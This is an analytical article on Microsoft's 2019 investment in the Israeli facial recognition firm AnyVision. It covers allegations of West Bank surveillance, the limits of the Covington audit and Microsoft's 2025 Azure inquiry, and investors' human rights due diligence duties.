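# The AnyVision case in debates on facial recognition ethics and responsible technology investment

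## What happened between Microsoft and AnyVision?

AnyVision was an Israeli company that sold facial recognition software to banks, casinos, stadiums, shops and governments. In June 2019 Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12, took a minority stake in it. Over the following months the Israeli business newspaper TheMarker and NBC News reported that the Israeli army was using the company's software to watch Palestinians in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Microsoft, which had published principles against that kind of surveillance, hired the US law firm Covington and Burling to investigate. In March 2020 Covington said it could not substantiate a breach of AnyVision's commitments, and Microsoft said it would sell its stake anyway. People now cite the episode in debates about the value of audits commissioned by investors, the obligations of investors to people affected by the products they fund,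 and the extent of Israel's biometric surveillance of Palestinians.

Two AnyVision systems come up in those arguments: the gates at army checkpoints and a camera-tracking product called Better Tomorrow. They use facial recognition differently, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

### Verification and identification

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and measures how closely they resemble the numbers from another picture. In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person first claims an identity, usually by presenting a card, and the software checks whether the live face matches the stored photo for that identity. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the software compares a face with every photo in a database to find out whose it is. The person does not have to claim an identity, so identification can work on someone who walks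 past a camera without knowing it is there.

AnyVision's checkpoint gates verify travellers' identities. The American network NPR described them in August 2019, in a report that the Florida station WLRN carries under the title *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns*. A Palestinian who wants a permit to enter Israel first gives fingerprints and a photo at a military office. At the crossing, the traveller puts an electronic ID card on a sensor and looks into a camera, the software compares the face with the photo on file, and panels open. A construction worker told NPR that the crossing used to take at least two hours and that he now passed through immediately.

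AnyVision defended the gates by comparing them to airports, where, as Biometric Update quoted the company, facial recognition works "in the same way and for the same purposes". This is a fair description of the mechanism, though airports use more than one kind of matching. *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology*, from Oxford's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, notes that US airports run one-to-one matching at security checkpoints and one-to-many matching at some boarding gates. The comparison also leaves out who has to submit to screening, since Israelis drive through separate West Bank checkpoints that don't have it.

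Verification also requires a database of photos, which could later be used for identification. Israeli defence officials told NPR that their database covered about 450,000 of the West Bank's 2.7 million Palestinians, up from a reported 383,000 three months earlier. *Report Calls for a Reset as Facial Recognition Transforms Border Crossings*, from the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, warns that governments increasingly repurpose border systems for public safety surveillance, and that the coercive setting of a border makes these systems easy to introduce.

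The NBC reporter Olivia Solon explained in *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?* that AnyVision's Better Tomorrow system identifies people in any live camera feed and follows them from one feed to the next. AnyVision described the system as "non-voluntary", since nobody needs to enrol before the cameras can detect them. The obvious worries are who goes on the watch list, on what suspicion, and what happens to everybody else whose face the cameras scan.

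False matches are also more common when software searches a watch list than when it checks a traveller against one card. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A gate makes one comparison per traveller, so an impostor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through on someone else's card. If the same software compares innocent passers-by with a watch list of 200,000 people, each will match two of them on average. A list of that length is realistic for the West Bank. Solon cites the Harvard researcher Yael Berda, who estimated in 2007, from conversations with former officials, that Israel's list of potential terrorists there had about 200,000 names. Some of the people listed had done no more than live in a village where Hamas was popular.

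Facial recognition at a checkpoint can do either. In November 2021, The Washington Post described army cameras in Hebron that recognise Palestinians before they show an identity card, in a report that Stars and Stripes reprinted.

### Microsoft's principles and M12's investment

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for laws on facial recognition in December 2018, six months before the company invested in AnyVision. In *Facial recognition*, a post on the company's blog, he raised concerns about bias, privacy, and governments that could combine ubiquitous cameras with cloud computing to follow "anyone anywhere", or everyone. He wanted the law to let police track a specified person in public only with a court order or in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury.

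Until such laws existed, the company would hold itself to six principles, which Microsoft (2018) listed as follows:

- **Fairness:** strive to treat all people fairly.
- **Transparency:** document what the technology can and cannot do.
- **Accountability:** help customers keep human control over uses that may seriously affect people.
- **Non-discrimination:** forbid unlawful discrimination in the terms of service.
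- **Notice and consent:** encourage private sector customers to tell people about the technology and obtain their consent.
- **Lawful surveillance:** argue for safeguards in law enforcement, and refuse to deploy the technology "in scenarios that we believe will put these freedoms at risk", meaning people's democratic freedoms.

The AnyVision affair was mainly about lawful surveillance, one of Microsoft's six facial recognition principles. The principle leaves Microsoft to judge the risk. Microsoft wrote it for its own deployments, so applying it to a company in which it only held shares required a further agreement. None of the six principles defines mass surveillance. Smith's post comes closest, and it takes a broad view that includes concern about continuous tracking of "specific individuals", even when the state is not following the whole population.

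M12 invested in AnyVision on 18 June 2019. According to Globes' *Facial recognition co AnyVision raises $31m*, M12, DFJ Growth and OG Technology Partners together put in $31 million. This completed a $74 million round, to which Lightspeed, Bosch, Qualcomm Ventures, Eldridge Industries and others had already contributed $43 million. The company's own announcement, which Oosto (AnyVision's later name) kept on its website, names the same investors. Neither source gives M12's share, but it must have been less than $31 million. Several reports, including Ynetnews' *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* and Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy*, nonetheless attribute the whole round to Microsoft. Some sources, such as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft criticised for investing in Israeli facial recognition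 company*, put the total at $78 million, though AnyVision and Globes both give $74 million.

In return, AnyVision agreed to comply with the six principles and gave Microsoft the right to audit it. The formal commitment was the Microsoft Global Finance Portfolio Company Pledge on Facial Recognition (the portfolio pledge). It is less clear how Microsoft meant to enforce it. In August 2019, M12 told NPR that "verification mechanisms" backed the commitment and that it was still discussing them with AnyVision. By October, Microsoft was telling Solon that it had secured audit rights. Both statements can be true if the contract gave a right to audit and left the details open, but they suggest that two months after investing, Microsoft had not settled how it would check compliance. Microsoft also declined to tell Solon how it defined the principles or how it had verified AnyVision's compliance before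 the deal.

### What reporters alleged and what AnyVision acknowledged

TheMarker reported in July 2019 that AnyVision was helping the army with two projects. One was the checkpoint gates, and the other, "much more confidential", used cameras deep inside the West Bank to spot and monitor potential attackers. TheMarker named no source for the camera project. The Jewish Independent's *Israeli facial recognition start-up secretly tracking Palestinians* (2019) carried an extract of the report on 19 July, and AURDIP, a French academics' association, reprinted the English version as *This Israeli Face-recognition Startup Is Secretly Tracking Palestinians*.

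Eylon Etshtein, AnyVision's chief executive and co-founder, told the paper that nobody except China did mass surveillance and that he sold only to democracies. The reporter objected that Israel does not govern the West Bank democratically. Etshtein called this a huge dilemma and said he was "not the guy to ask".

In August a company spokesman confirmed the checkpoint work to NPR. Neither AnyVision nor Israeli defence officials would confirm the camera project. NPR also found that another Israeli firm, TSG IT Advanced Systems, had told a defence news site that it built the Defense Ministry a system that used roadside cameras in the West Bank to find cars, and then added facial recognition. In the quoted remark, TSG's chief executive did not say whose recognition software it was. The army could therefore have had face-scanning cameras along the roads without buying them from AnyVision.

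Solon's investigation for NBC followed in October and went furthest. Five sources "familiar with the matter" told her that AnyVision's technology powered a secret military surveillance project throughout the West Bank. One said the project was nicknamed "Google Ayosh". "Google" referred to searching for people, and Google itself was not involved. +972 Magazine's *The watchful eye of Israel's surveillance empire* explains that "Ayosh" is an acronym for Judea and Samaria, the Israeli government's term for the West Bank.

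All five sources were anonymous, and Solon published no technical document that tied Better Tomorrow to army cameras in the West Bank. But AnyVision won the Israel Defense Prize in 2018 for a classified project, and Solon saw a photo of the team with a certificate praising its "direct contribution to the prevention of terror attacks". At the presentation, the defence minister credited the unnamed winner with preventing hundreds of attacks by using large amounts of data. That description doesn't fit the checkpoint gates well, because NPR reported that they only began to roll out late in 2018. The prize is therefore decent evidence that AnyVision did security work for the state beyond the gates, but weaker evidence for "Google Ayosh" in particular, since the text Solon quotes from the certificate includes no product or place name.

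Solon also reported that Israeli police had used AnyVision's technology to track suspects in East Jerusalem. She obtained a demonstration video that purported to show live feeds of people, including children, walking through the city. AnyVision replied that the video did not reflect an "ongoing customer relationship", which does not rule out a past one.

AnyVision acknowledged much less, only that its software was used at the checkpoints, which Solon counted as 27. That figure matches a February 2019 army statement, quoted by TheMarker, about 27 new "biometric crossings".

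The company's answers on everything else changed. When Solon first approached him, Etshtein denied any knowledge of "Google Ayosh", threatened to sue, disputed that the West Bank was occupied and suggested that a Palestinian activist group must be funding her. AnyVision then apologised for the outburst, and Etshtein wrote that a private company could not speak for any country or institution. Days later the company was "affirmatively denying" any project beyond the checkpoints. Boing Boing quotes a more categorical denial to NBC from the same month, in which AnyVision said that nobody was using the technology for surveillance in the West Bank or Gaza and that it would not allow such use. Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank* reports that Max Constant, the chief commercial officer, repeated the denial of any project beyond the checkpoints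 in an email to a trade publication in late 2019.

These shifts are a reason to give the final denial little weight, but they are also weak evidence for the allegation. A firm with nothing to hide and a badly briefed chief executive might have produced the same sequence, and so might a firm whose classified contract forbade it to confirm anything.

### The audit, the sale and the company afterwards

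Microsoft told Solon in October 2019 that a third-party audit was going ahead. On 15 November it named the auditors as a team of former federal prosecutors at Covington, led by former US Attorney General Eric Holder. Biometric Update's *Former U.S. Attorney General to audit AnyVision* adds that Holder had earlier investigated controversies at Uber and Airbnb. Some accounts date the audit to October and others to November. Matt O'Brien (2020) of the Associated Press reports in *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* that Holder's team was asked in October, so November was probably only when the request became public.

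Microsoft and AnyVision announced the result on 27 March 2020 in M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020). They said that, on the available evidence, AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged mass surveillance programme in the West Bank and never had, and that Covington could not substantiate a breach of the portfolio pledge. Microsoft still decided to sell its shares, citing a minority investor's limited control, and to make no more minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition.

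It is uncertain when the sale went through. In November 2021 the Washington Post reported that Microsoft said it had pulled out during the fighting between Israel and Hamas that May, fourteen months after the joint statement. A closing that late is quite possible, since a Microsoft spokesman had no timeline or buyer to share on the day of the announcement, according to iTnews' *Microsoft to divest AnyVision stake, end face recognition investing*. The Israeli business daily Calcalist treated the divestment as complete in March 2020 (Orbach, 2020, *Face Recognition Startup AnyVision Continues Layoff Spree*), though it may have mistaken the announcement for the sale. The May 2021 date rests on one parenthetical sentence in the Post that names no spokesperson. Whichever date is right, Microsoft had announced its decision by March 2020, so the fighting in 2021 cannot have prompted it.

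AnyVision shrank at first, and by May 2020 it had dismissed dozens of employees. Orbach attributed the dismissals to the pandemic's effect on business. Headlines on the *AnyVision* page of CTech, Calcalist's English edition, report talks in September 2020 with the Israeli arms maker Rafael about a joint defence company, and a $235 million funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank in July 2021. AnyVision changed its name to Oosto in November 2021, according to DIMSE, a database of Israeli military and security exports.

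In January 2025 the American parking company Metropolis bought Oosto for $125 million, about a third of the $352 million that investors had put in. Globes' *Metropolis buys Israeli facial recognition co Oosto* describes an all-share deal, while CTech's *Facial recognition firm Oosto, formerly AnyVision, sold for $125M after raising $352M* reports that Metropolis paid mostly in shares. Oosto's website now carries the banner "Oosto is now Metropolis". The purchase gave Metropolis live facial recognition. In an interview with Fortune (2026), its chief executive promoted what he called the "recognition economy", in which cameras in garages, hotel lobbies and shops recognize customers as they arrive, without a ticket or a card.

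## What can an audit commissioned by the investor establish?

The AnyVision audit is good evidence about what AnyVision sold and recorded, but much weaker evidence about what the Israeli army did in secret. People who cite it as an exoneration tend to overlook this difference. Microsoft's contractual right to audit gave Covington access to a private company that reporters could only question from outside. But Microsoft also chose and paid the auditor, the public has seen only a summary of the findings, and Covington acknowledged that the law prevented it from seeing some information.

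### What Covington examined

Microsoft promised at the start that Holder's team would review documents and interview AnyVision employees and others on the ground. It also promised to end the relationship if AnyVision had violated its principles, as Biometric Update reported. AnyVision welcomed the audit, and Constant, its chief commercial officer, looked forward to it "validating our high standards".

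Accounts differ slightly on what the audit was meant to determine. Dastin (2019) reported in *Microsoft to probe work of Israeli facial recognition startup it funded* that Holder would investigate whether the use of AnyVision's technology complied with Microsoft's ethics principles in general. O'Brien, writing after the result, described the question more narrowly, as whether the company's applications complied with Microsoft's principles against using facial recognition for mass surveillance. The difference matters because the portfolio pledge covered all six principles, while the only reason Microsoft and AnyVision gave for finding no breach concerned mass surveillance.

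Covington interviewed AnyVision employees and unnamed third parties. Biometric Update adds that the firm reviewed company records and technical specifications, watched product demonstrations and visited AnyVision's premises, which O'Brien places in Holon, near Tel Aviv. O'Brien also mentions accounting records, which were probably the most useful part because a supplier's books should show who paid for a camera network across the West Bank. If AnyVision sold its software through a defence contractor, though, they might show only the middleman. Specifications and demonstrations reveal what a product can do, but not where a customer has installed it, and nobody disputed what Better Tomorrow could do. None of the reported steps involved inspecting the army's own systems.

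Covington conceded part of this in a caveat, quoted by Windows Central, that the review was "limited in certain respects by legal restrictions on the disclosure of sensitive information". That could mean a few redacted lines or an entire contract. Either way, the project that NBC's sources described was a military secret, so the restrictions would have applied to the documents most likely to settle the matter.

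iTnews worked from a copy of the findings that Microsoft published on M12's website. M12 called the document a "complete summary", but no interview notes, list of documents or longer report has become public. Neither the joint statement nor the press accounts of the summary define mass surveillance, so readers can't tell what Covington was looking for.

### "Demonstrated" and "could not substantiate"

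In their joint statement, Microsoft and AnyVision said the evidence "demonstrated" that AnyVision's technology had never powered the alleged programme. They made a weaker claim about the pledge, saying that Covington "could not substantiate a breach" of it.

The first claim is about the West Bank, and it is false if the alleged programme existed and ran on AnyVision's software. The second is about the investigation, and it would be true whether AnyVision kept the pledge or broke it in a way that Covington couldn't detect. If mass surveillance was the only possible breach, the second claim follows from the first. Establishing the second, however, does not establish the first.

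Covington might have been able to establish the first. A full list of contracts, or licence records that tied every installation to a place, would be strong evidence for a negative claim. But an investigator who can't see classified contracts can't show that none of them covers a camera network, and Covington said that it hadn't seen everything. Unless the missing material was trivial, "demonstrated" is too strong, and "could not substantiate" is the safer wording to quote.

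How much a clean audit should reassure a reader depends on *d*, the chance that the audit would have detected a real programme. Let *p* be the probability the reader gave the alleged programme before the audit. If we assume that Covington would never have reported a breach by mistake, the reader's estimate after a clean result should be *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Someone who starts at 50% and thinks the audit had a 90% chance of detection should drop to about 9%. If secrecy cut that chance to 30%, the estimate should fall only to about 41%. These numbers are invented, and outsiders would need the unpublished material to judge the true value of *d*.

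The denial is also narrow, covering only a "mass" surveillance programme "in the West Bank". TheMarker had described cameras used to look for potential attackers. A lawyer could call that targeted surveillance because the army would be searching for particular people, even though the cameras would scan every passing face. NBC had also reported that police used AnyVision's technology to track suspects in East Jerusalem, which Israel annexed and does not treat as part of the West Bank. It is unclear whether Covington counted either case.

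Reporters soon dropped these qualifications and presented the audit's failure to find a breach as a finding that no breach had occurred. Weiss (2020) wrote in *Microsoft Divests from AnyVision After Audit into Alleged Mass Surveillance Program* that Holder's team had concluded that AnyVision "had not violated" its pledge. Lazaroff reported in the Jerusalem Post article *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial recognition firm AnyVision* that Covington had said the investment did not breach company policy.

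### Did the checkpoints comply with the pledge?

Covington confirmed, in a passage of its summary that Lazaroff quotes, that AnyVision's software was in use at crossings between Israel and the West Bank, as the company had acknowledged. The next sentence introduces the denial of mass surveillance with "however". The summary thus presents the software's use at the crossings as an admitted fact that raises no problem, although Microsoft's principles cover more than mass surveillance.

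Read literally, the notice and consent principle covers only private sector customers, not armies, so the gates don't violate it. The idea behind the principle is harder to satisfy. A labourer who looks into a camera at a turnstile has had notice, but he hasn't meaningfully consented if he would lose his job by refusing. AnyVision could fairly reply that no border guard asks for consent to an identity check, and that the gates replaced a slower check that was just as compulsory. That is a decent defence of the software, but it concedes that consent has no place at a checkpoint.

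The principle of lawful surveillance, which is meant to protect democratic freedoms, is more awkward for AnyVision. The gates depend on a database of several hundred thousand faces. A military government runs the database, and the people in it cannot vote that government out. AnyVision's best argument is that checking a face against a card is not surveillance. But if this setting raises no concern, it is hard to see which democratic freedoms the principle protects.

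A breach would be difficult to prove, however, because the principle leaves Microsoft to judge the risk, and AnyVision had confirmed the checkpoint work to Microsoft. If Microsoft knew about the work and did not think it endangered anyone's freedom, an auditor could hardly find that AnyVision had broken the principle. Covington could at most have told Microsoft that its judgment was wrong, which is outside the scope of auditing AnyVision.

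Campaigners objected to the gates themselves. Mondoweiss' *A huge and timely BDS victory* (2020) describes a petition with more than 75,000 signatures that activists and Microsoft employees took to Microsoft's headquarters in January 2020, during the audit. Jewish Voice for Peace, one of the organisers, argued that there was nothing ethical about the daily humiliation of Palestinians at checkpoints, and that technology funded by Microsoft made it worse. An inquiry into secret cameras could not resolve this objection, which concerned something AnyVision admitted. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Privacy and discrimination concerns over AnyVision facial recognition technology at Palestine checkpoints* records that AnyVision did not respond when the centre raised similar concerns.

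### Does it matter that Microsoft paid?

Covington had already served as Microsoft's co-counsel in a successful fight against a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, work it publicised in *Firm Ranked Among Top 15 Investigations Practices* (2016). A firm that has acted for a client, and might like to again, has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. In The National Law Journal's *Corporate America Confronting Racism and Sexual Misconduct Turns to Big Law* (2021), Holder accepted that employees may doubt at the outset whether a firm hired by the board or in-house lawyers can be objective. He was discussing reviews of racism and misconduct at work, but Palestinians who pass through the gates have at least as much reason for doubt, and they have no standing in the client's company.

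Experimental evidence from a distant field, pollution auditing, suggests that such incentives matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. Those auditors systematically reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

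The AnyVision audit also differs from the Gujarat system in that the audited company did not pay for it. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) distinguish first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by its contractors, and third-party audits by people with no contract with the company under examination. Covington fits none of these categories neatly, because it worked for AnyVision's shareholder and gained access through the shareholder's contract. Not all of Microsoft's interests favoured clearing AnyVision. A breach would have embarrassed the company, since M12 had invested only months earlier, but Microsoft was also under pressure to show that it would enforce its principles, and it could afford to lose the stake.

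The secrecy of the evidence is a bigger weakness than the fee. Readers who suspect bias can test the audit's argument only if it is published. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend clearly defined standards, disclosure of the key parts of an audit for peer review, and a direct role for the people most likely to suffer harm. On the public record, the AnyVision audit does badly on all three. Microsoft did not define mass surveillance or publish the evidence, and "third parties" could mean Palestinians from the West Bank or AnyVision's business partners.

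*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance and so help to excuse the harms they should expose. The label fits the AnyVision case only partly. Microsoft did not use the clean result to justify keeping its shares, as a company intent on audit-washing presumably would have. But the audit gave AnyVision a public statement, under a former attorney general's name, that was stronger than the disclosed evidence could support.

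### Microsoft's cloud inquiries

Five years later Microsoft faced another allegation that its business was helping Israel to watch Palestinians, this time through its own products. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review, with extra fact-finding by an outside firm that it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and studied documents. They found no evidence that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, or its AI tools had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported that Microsoft also acknowledged in the statement that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war.

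Microsoft acknowledged that this review was limited because the company could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Covington would have faced the same problem in 2019 if the army had run AnyVision's software on its own machines.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, published much more specific allegations about Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency. They reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day in a separate, customised area of Azure (summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*). Nine days later Microsoft hired Covington to investigate, with technical consultants working under it, and promised to publish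 the factual findings. An organiser of No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees and other activists, told The Spokesman-Review that the inquiry was "nothing more than a stalling tactic".

On 25 September, six weeks after hiring Covington, Microsoft told its staff that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian and said the newspaper's outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

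Edelson (2026) of the Israeli news site Ynet reported the outcome of the completed inquiry on 5 June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the September findings unchanged. Microsoft, Covington and the consultants never opened the ministry's content and relied on Microsoft's own business data. Microsoft does not mention AnyVision in the summary, and neither do Human Rights Watch or the technology site The Decoder in their comments on the inquiry, so the comparison here is not theirs. But the two cases share a client, a law firm and an allegation of mass surveillance by the Israeli military, and the second is of some help in understanding the first.

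The cloud inquiry is the best evidence against the claim that an auditor always finds what its client wants. In May Microsoft said it had no evidence of a breach of its terms, but by September Covington had found enough for Microsoft to cut off services to a military customer. However, Covington confirmed parts of a story that a newspaper had already published with the support of leaked documents, and nothing in Microsoft's summary goes beyond that story. The inquiry is therefore evidence that Covington will confirm bad news when others have found it first, but not that it would uncover bad news alone. That limitation matters for AnyVision because NBC had five anonymous sources and no technical documents.

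The May result also shows that a "no evidence" finding can be unreliable. The first reviewers mainly looked for harm in Gaza, so they weren't simply wrong, but they also reported no breach of the terms of service. That finding was reversed less than five months later, after outsiders supplied what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations". There was no comparable second review of AnyVision. The 2020 finding may still be correct, but it is best treated as provisional, particularly since Covington had business records in both inquiries but no direct view of the military's activity in either.

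A cloud company meters its customers' usage, so Microsoft's records could show storage in the Netherlands without anyone opening the customer's files. A firm that licenses software to run on a customer's own computers may have no such records.

Microsoft also acted on different standards of proof. In 2020 it treated the absence of a substantiated breach as clearing AnyVision. In 2025 it suspended services on partial evidence and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. It has never explicitly said that the ministry broke them. The second approach suits cases in which the customer holds the decisive evidence, because it puts the burden of explanation on the customer.

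### What Microsoft has left unpublished

Microsoft promised to share Covington's factual findings but disclosed very little. The final summary describes the evidence in two sentences, without specifying which parts of the Guardian's report that evidence supported and which it did not. Most of the rest covers Microsoft's general policies and five areas of reform, including stricter reviews before national security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances outside the United States, and a channel for anonymous complaints.

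The summary gives too little attention to the clearances. An employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a military customer is doing and be unable to tell headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the summary omits the departure of Microsoft Israel's chief, Alon Haimovich, and several other managers. It cites a Globes report that Microsoft had investigated whether the Israeli unit was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. If a parent company can struggle to get such information from its own subsidiary, a minority shareholder's auditors would have struggled at least as much to get it from AnyVision.

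The Decoder also objects that nobody examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft can defend this, since customers of all kinds would have reason to worry if it opened their files whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But the privacy of the ministry's files doesn't explain why Microsoft withheld so much of what Covington learned from Microsoft's own records.

In October 2025, while the review was still in progress, rights groups published a letter asking about its scope. According to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), they urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. Human Rights Watch also complained that Microsoft had not disclosed whether it had carried out the heightened human rights due diligence required in conflict zones. The dispute continued after the final summary. Tech Justice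 Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced that a coalition of legal and human rights groups had sent Microsoft a second warning about its Israeli contracts on 7 December 2026.

Microsoft could answer some doubts about both inquiries without exposing military secrets or customer files. In the AnyVision inquiry, it could publish the definition of mass surveillance that Covington used, say whether the investigators spoke to any of NBC's sources, and describe the kinds of records they were legally barred from seeing.

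## What does the case show about investors' responsibility?

The size of M12's stake limited what Microsoft could achieve at AnyVision but did not lower the standard of care Microsoft owed before it invested. Both points follow from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Microsoft says its human rights programme aligns with. Microsoft has explained why it left AnyVision but not how it decided the investment was safe to make, so the case is a better argument for checking companies before investing than for divesting later.

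### How the Guiding Principles treat a minority shareholder

The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm linked to their business. *Taking stock of investor implementation of the Guiding Principles* (2021), a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, states that the responsibility covers investors of every size and ownership structure. The group's later report, *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024), explicitly includes venture capital funds.

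A company's responsibility for addressing a harm depends on how it is involved. If it causes the harm, it must stop. If it contributes to harm done by somebody else, it must end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its power to change the wrongdoer's conduct, to reduce any remaining harm. If it is only "directly linked" to the harm through a business partner, without having contributed to it, it must use what leverage it has and try to get more if it has too little, but it does not have to compensate the victims itself.

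John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the Principles, rejected the argument sometimes made by investors that a small shareholding is too remote to count as a link, in an interview reported by Brooksbank (2015) in *Human rights principles clearly apply to minority investors*. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, also rejects it in *How the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises Relate to Investors*, arguing that no link between two organisations is more direct than ownership. It compares investors with Nike, which long ago accepted some responsibility for its suppliers' factories. The UN human rights office went further, confirming that banks have responsibilities even for companies whose shares they hold only on behalf of clients. BankTrack, which campaigns on bank finance, and OECD Watch had requested its advice because of a complaint about the Swiss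 bank UBS and the Chinese surveillance company Hikvision. M12's responsibility is easier to establish because it bought AnyVision shares for Microsoft's own account.

Microsoft did not cause any harm at the checkpoints, and it is hard to show that it contributed to any. The gates began to roll out months before M12 invested, and nothing suggests that M12 managed the company. The argument for contribution would be much stronger if M12 had known that its money would pay for more surveillance in the West Bank. On the public evidence, "directly linked" is the best description, at least for the gates, whose use AnyVision acknowledged. For the gates, that description assumes that they harm someone. The duty to investigate also covers potential harm, so it applied to Microsoft even if the gates harmed nobody and the reports about secret cameras were false.

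### What Microsoft should have checked before investing

Investors should begin due diligence before they invest and continue it for as long as they hold the shares. The Working Group asks them to start from risks to people rather than risks to returns, and to prioritize the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Investors should also draw on human rights expertise and consult the people who might be affected.

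AnyVision should have ranked high on any such list. It sold facial recognition to governments, had won a defence prize for classified work, and supplied an army that controls the movement of people who cannot vote for the government that commands it. Truthout's *Microsoft Funds Facial Recognition Technology Secretly Tested on Palestinians*, written by a campaigner against the investment, adds that former Israeli security officials led the company and that former or serving Mossad officers advised it. None of this proves abuse, but M12 had reason to ask which security agencies used the software, where and on whom, and to put the same questions to Palestinians or organisations that represent them.

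Microsoft took one useful precaution by setting two conditions, the portfolio pledge and the right to audit. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advises institutional investors to set conditions before they invest, in guidance published in 2017. But NBC found that Microsoft would not explain how it had verified AnyVision's compliance before the deal. Mondoweiss' *How Microsoft is invested in Israeli settler-colonialism* quotes the AI Now Institute, a research centre founded with Microsoft's financial support, which found it "perplexing" that AnyVision claimed to have passed a vetting against Microsoft's ethical commitments.

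Microsoft may have made checks, but its refusal to answer is still a shortcoming, because the Principles require companies to account for how they address their effects on human rights. Confidentiality might excuse Microsoft from disclosing AnyVision's contracts, but hardly from describing its own method of checking.

A conventional check of AnyVision might well have found nothing. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reports that investors learn about human rights problems mainly from company disclosures, the media and commercial ratings. The ratings tend to record whether a company has a human rights policy and whether it has already been in a public controversy. In June 2019, AnyVision had just signed a pledge, its military work was classified, and TheMarker would not publish its report for another month. To learn much, investors would probably have had to question the company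 and people in the West Bank directly.

Few venture capital firms seem to do even the conventional check. Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) surveyed the 50 venture capital firms that had raised the most money over five years, plus three start-up accelerators. Amnesty read the firms' websites, wrote to all 53 and followed up two weeks later, and six replied. It found no evidence of a human rights due diligence policy at 44 of them (83%). Another eight had or were developing broader policies on environmental and social risks, but gave too little detail for Amnesty to judge them. Only the London firm Atomico potentially met the UN standard, and even it did not report publicly on the risks it had found.

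Amnesty concludes that every firm without evidence of adequate due diligence is failing in its responsibility. That is a fair criticism of their secrecy, since the Principles require disclosure, but some of these firms may screen investments privately. The sample also leaves out almost all of the nearly 3,000 venture capital funds then in existence. Even so, Microsoft looks better in comparison with the firms surveyed, because it demanded a written pledge and a right to audit, which was more than most of the industry could show.

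The survey also helps explain why UN bodies and campaigners turned to venture capital. Muñoz Quick (2021), in *Reimagining Investment*, calls venture capital firms gatekeepers because their early funding determines which technologies reach the market. In January 2021, the UN human rights office published a briefing for technology investors, *Rights-respecting investment in technology companies* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2021), which covers widespread infringements of privacy and algorithmic discrimination. The briefing came too late for M12, but investors' general duty to examine companies before investing was already eight years old when M12 bought its shares.

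### Why Microsoft sold

Microsoft attributed the sale to its limited control as a minority investor, not to anything Covington had found. In the joint statement published by M12, it said the audit had underlined how difficult it is to hold a small stake in a business whose technology is sensitive, because a minority shareholder generally has less oversight and control than Microsoft has over its own products. It therefore changed its global investment policy to end minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition, and shifted its focus to commercial relationships, which it expected to give it more oversight and control.

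The policy covers only minority stakes in companies that sell facial recognition. It still allows Microsoft to buy such a company outright, sell it cloud services, or take minority stakes in companies that sell other surveillance tools, such as software for analysing phone calls.

The Guiding Principles allow this kind of exit, but only after other steps. An investor that lacks leverage should first try to increase it, for example by working with others. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after assessing whether its departure would harm anyone. The decision also depends on how severe the abuse is and how much the relationship matters to the investor. The OECD treats divestment as a last resort for cases where attempts to reduce the harm have failed or aren't feasible, or where the harm is very severe.

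Microsoft could have approached the other shareholders, who included Qualcomm, Bosch and Lightspeed, about setting common conditions on military sales. The joint statement mentions no such attempt, and no assessment of how selling Microsoft's stake would affect Palestinians. In Microsoft's defence, a few technology investors were unlikely to persuade AnyVision to give up a contract with its own country's army, and secrecy law would have prevented them from checking whether it had complied. An investor that can't find out what a company does with its most dangerous product has a good reason to leave, but Microsoft had the same reason not to invest in June 2019.

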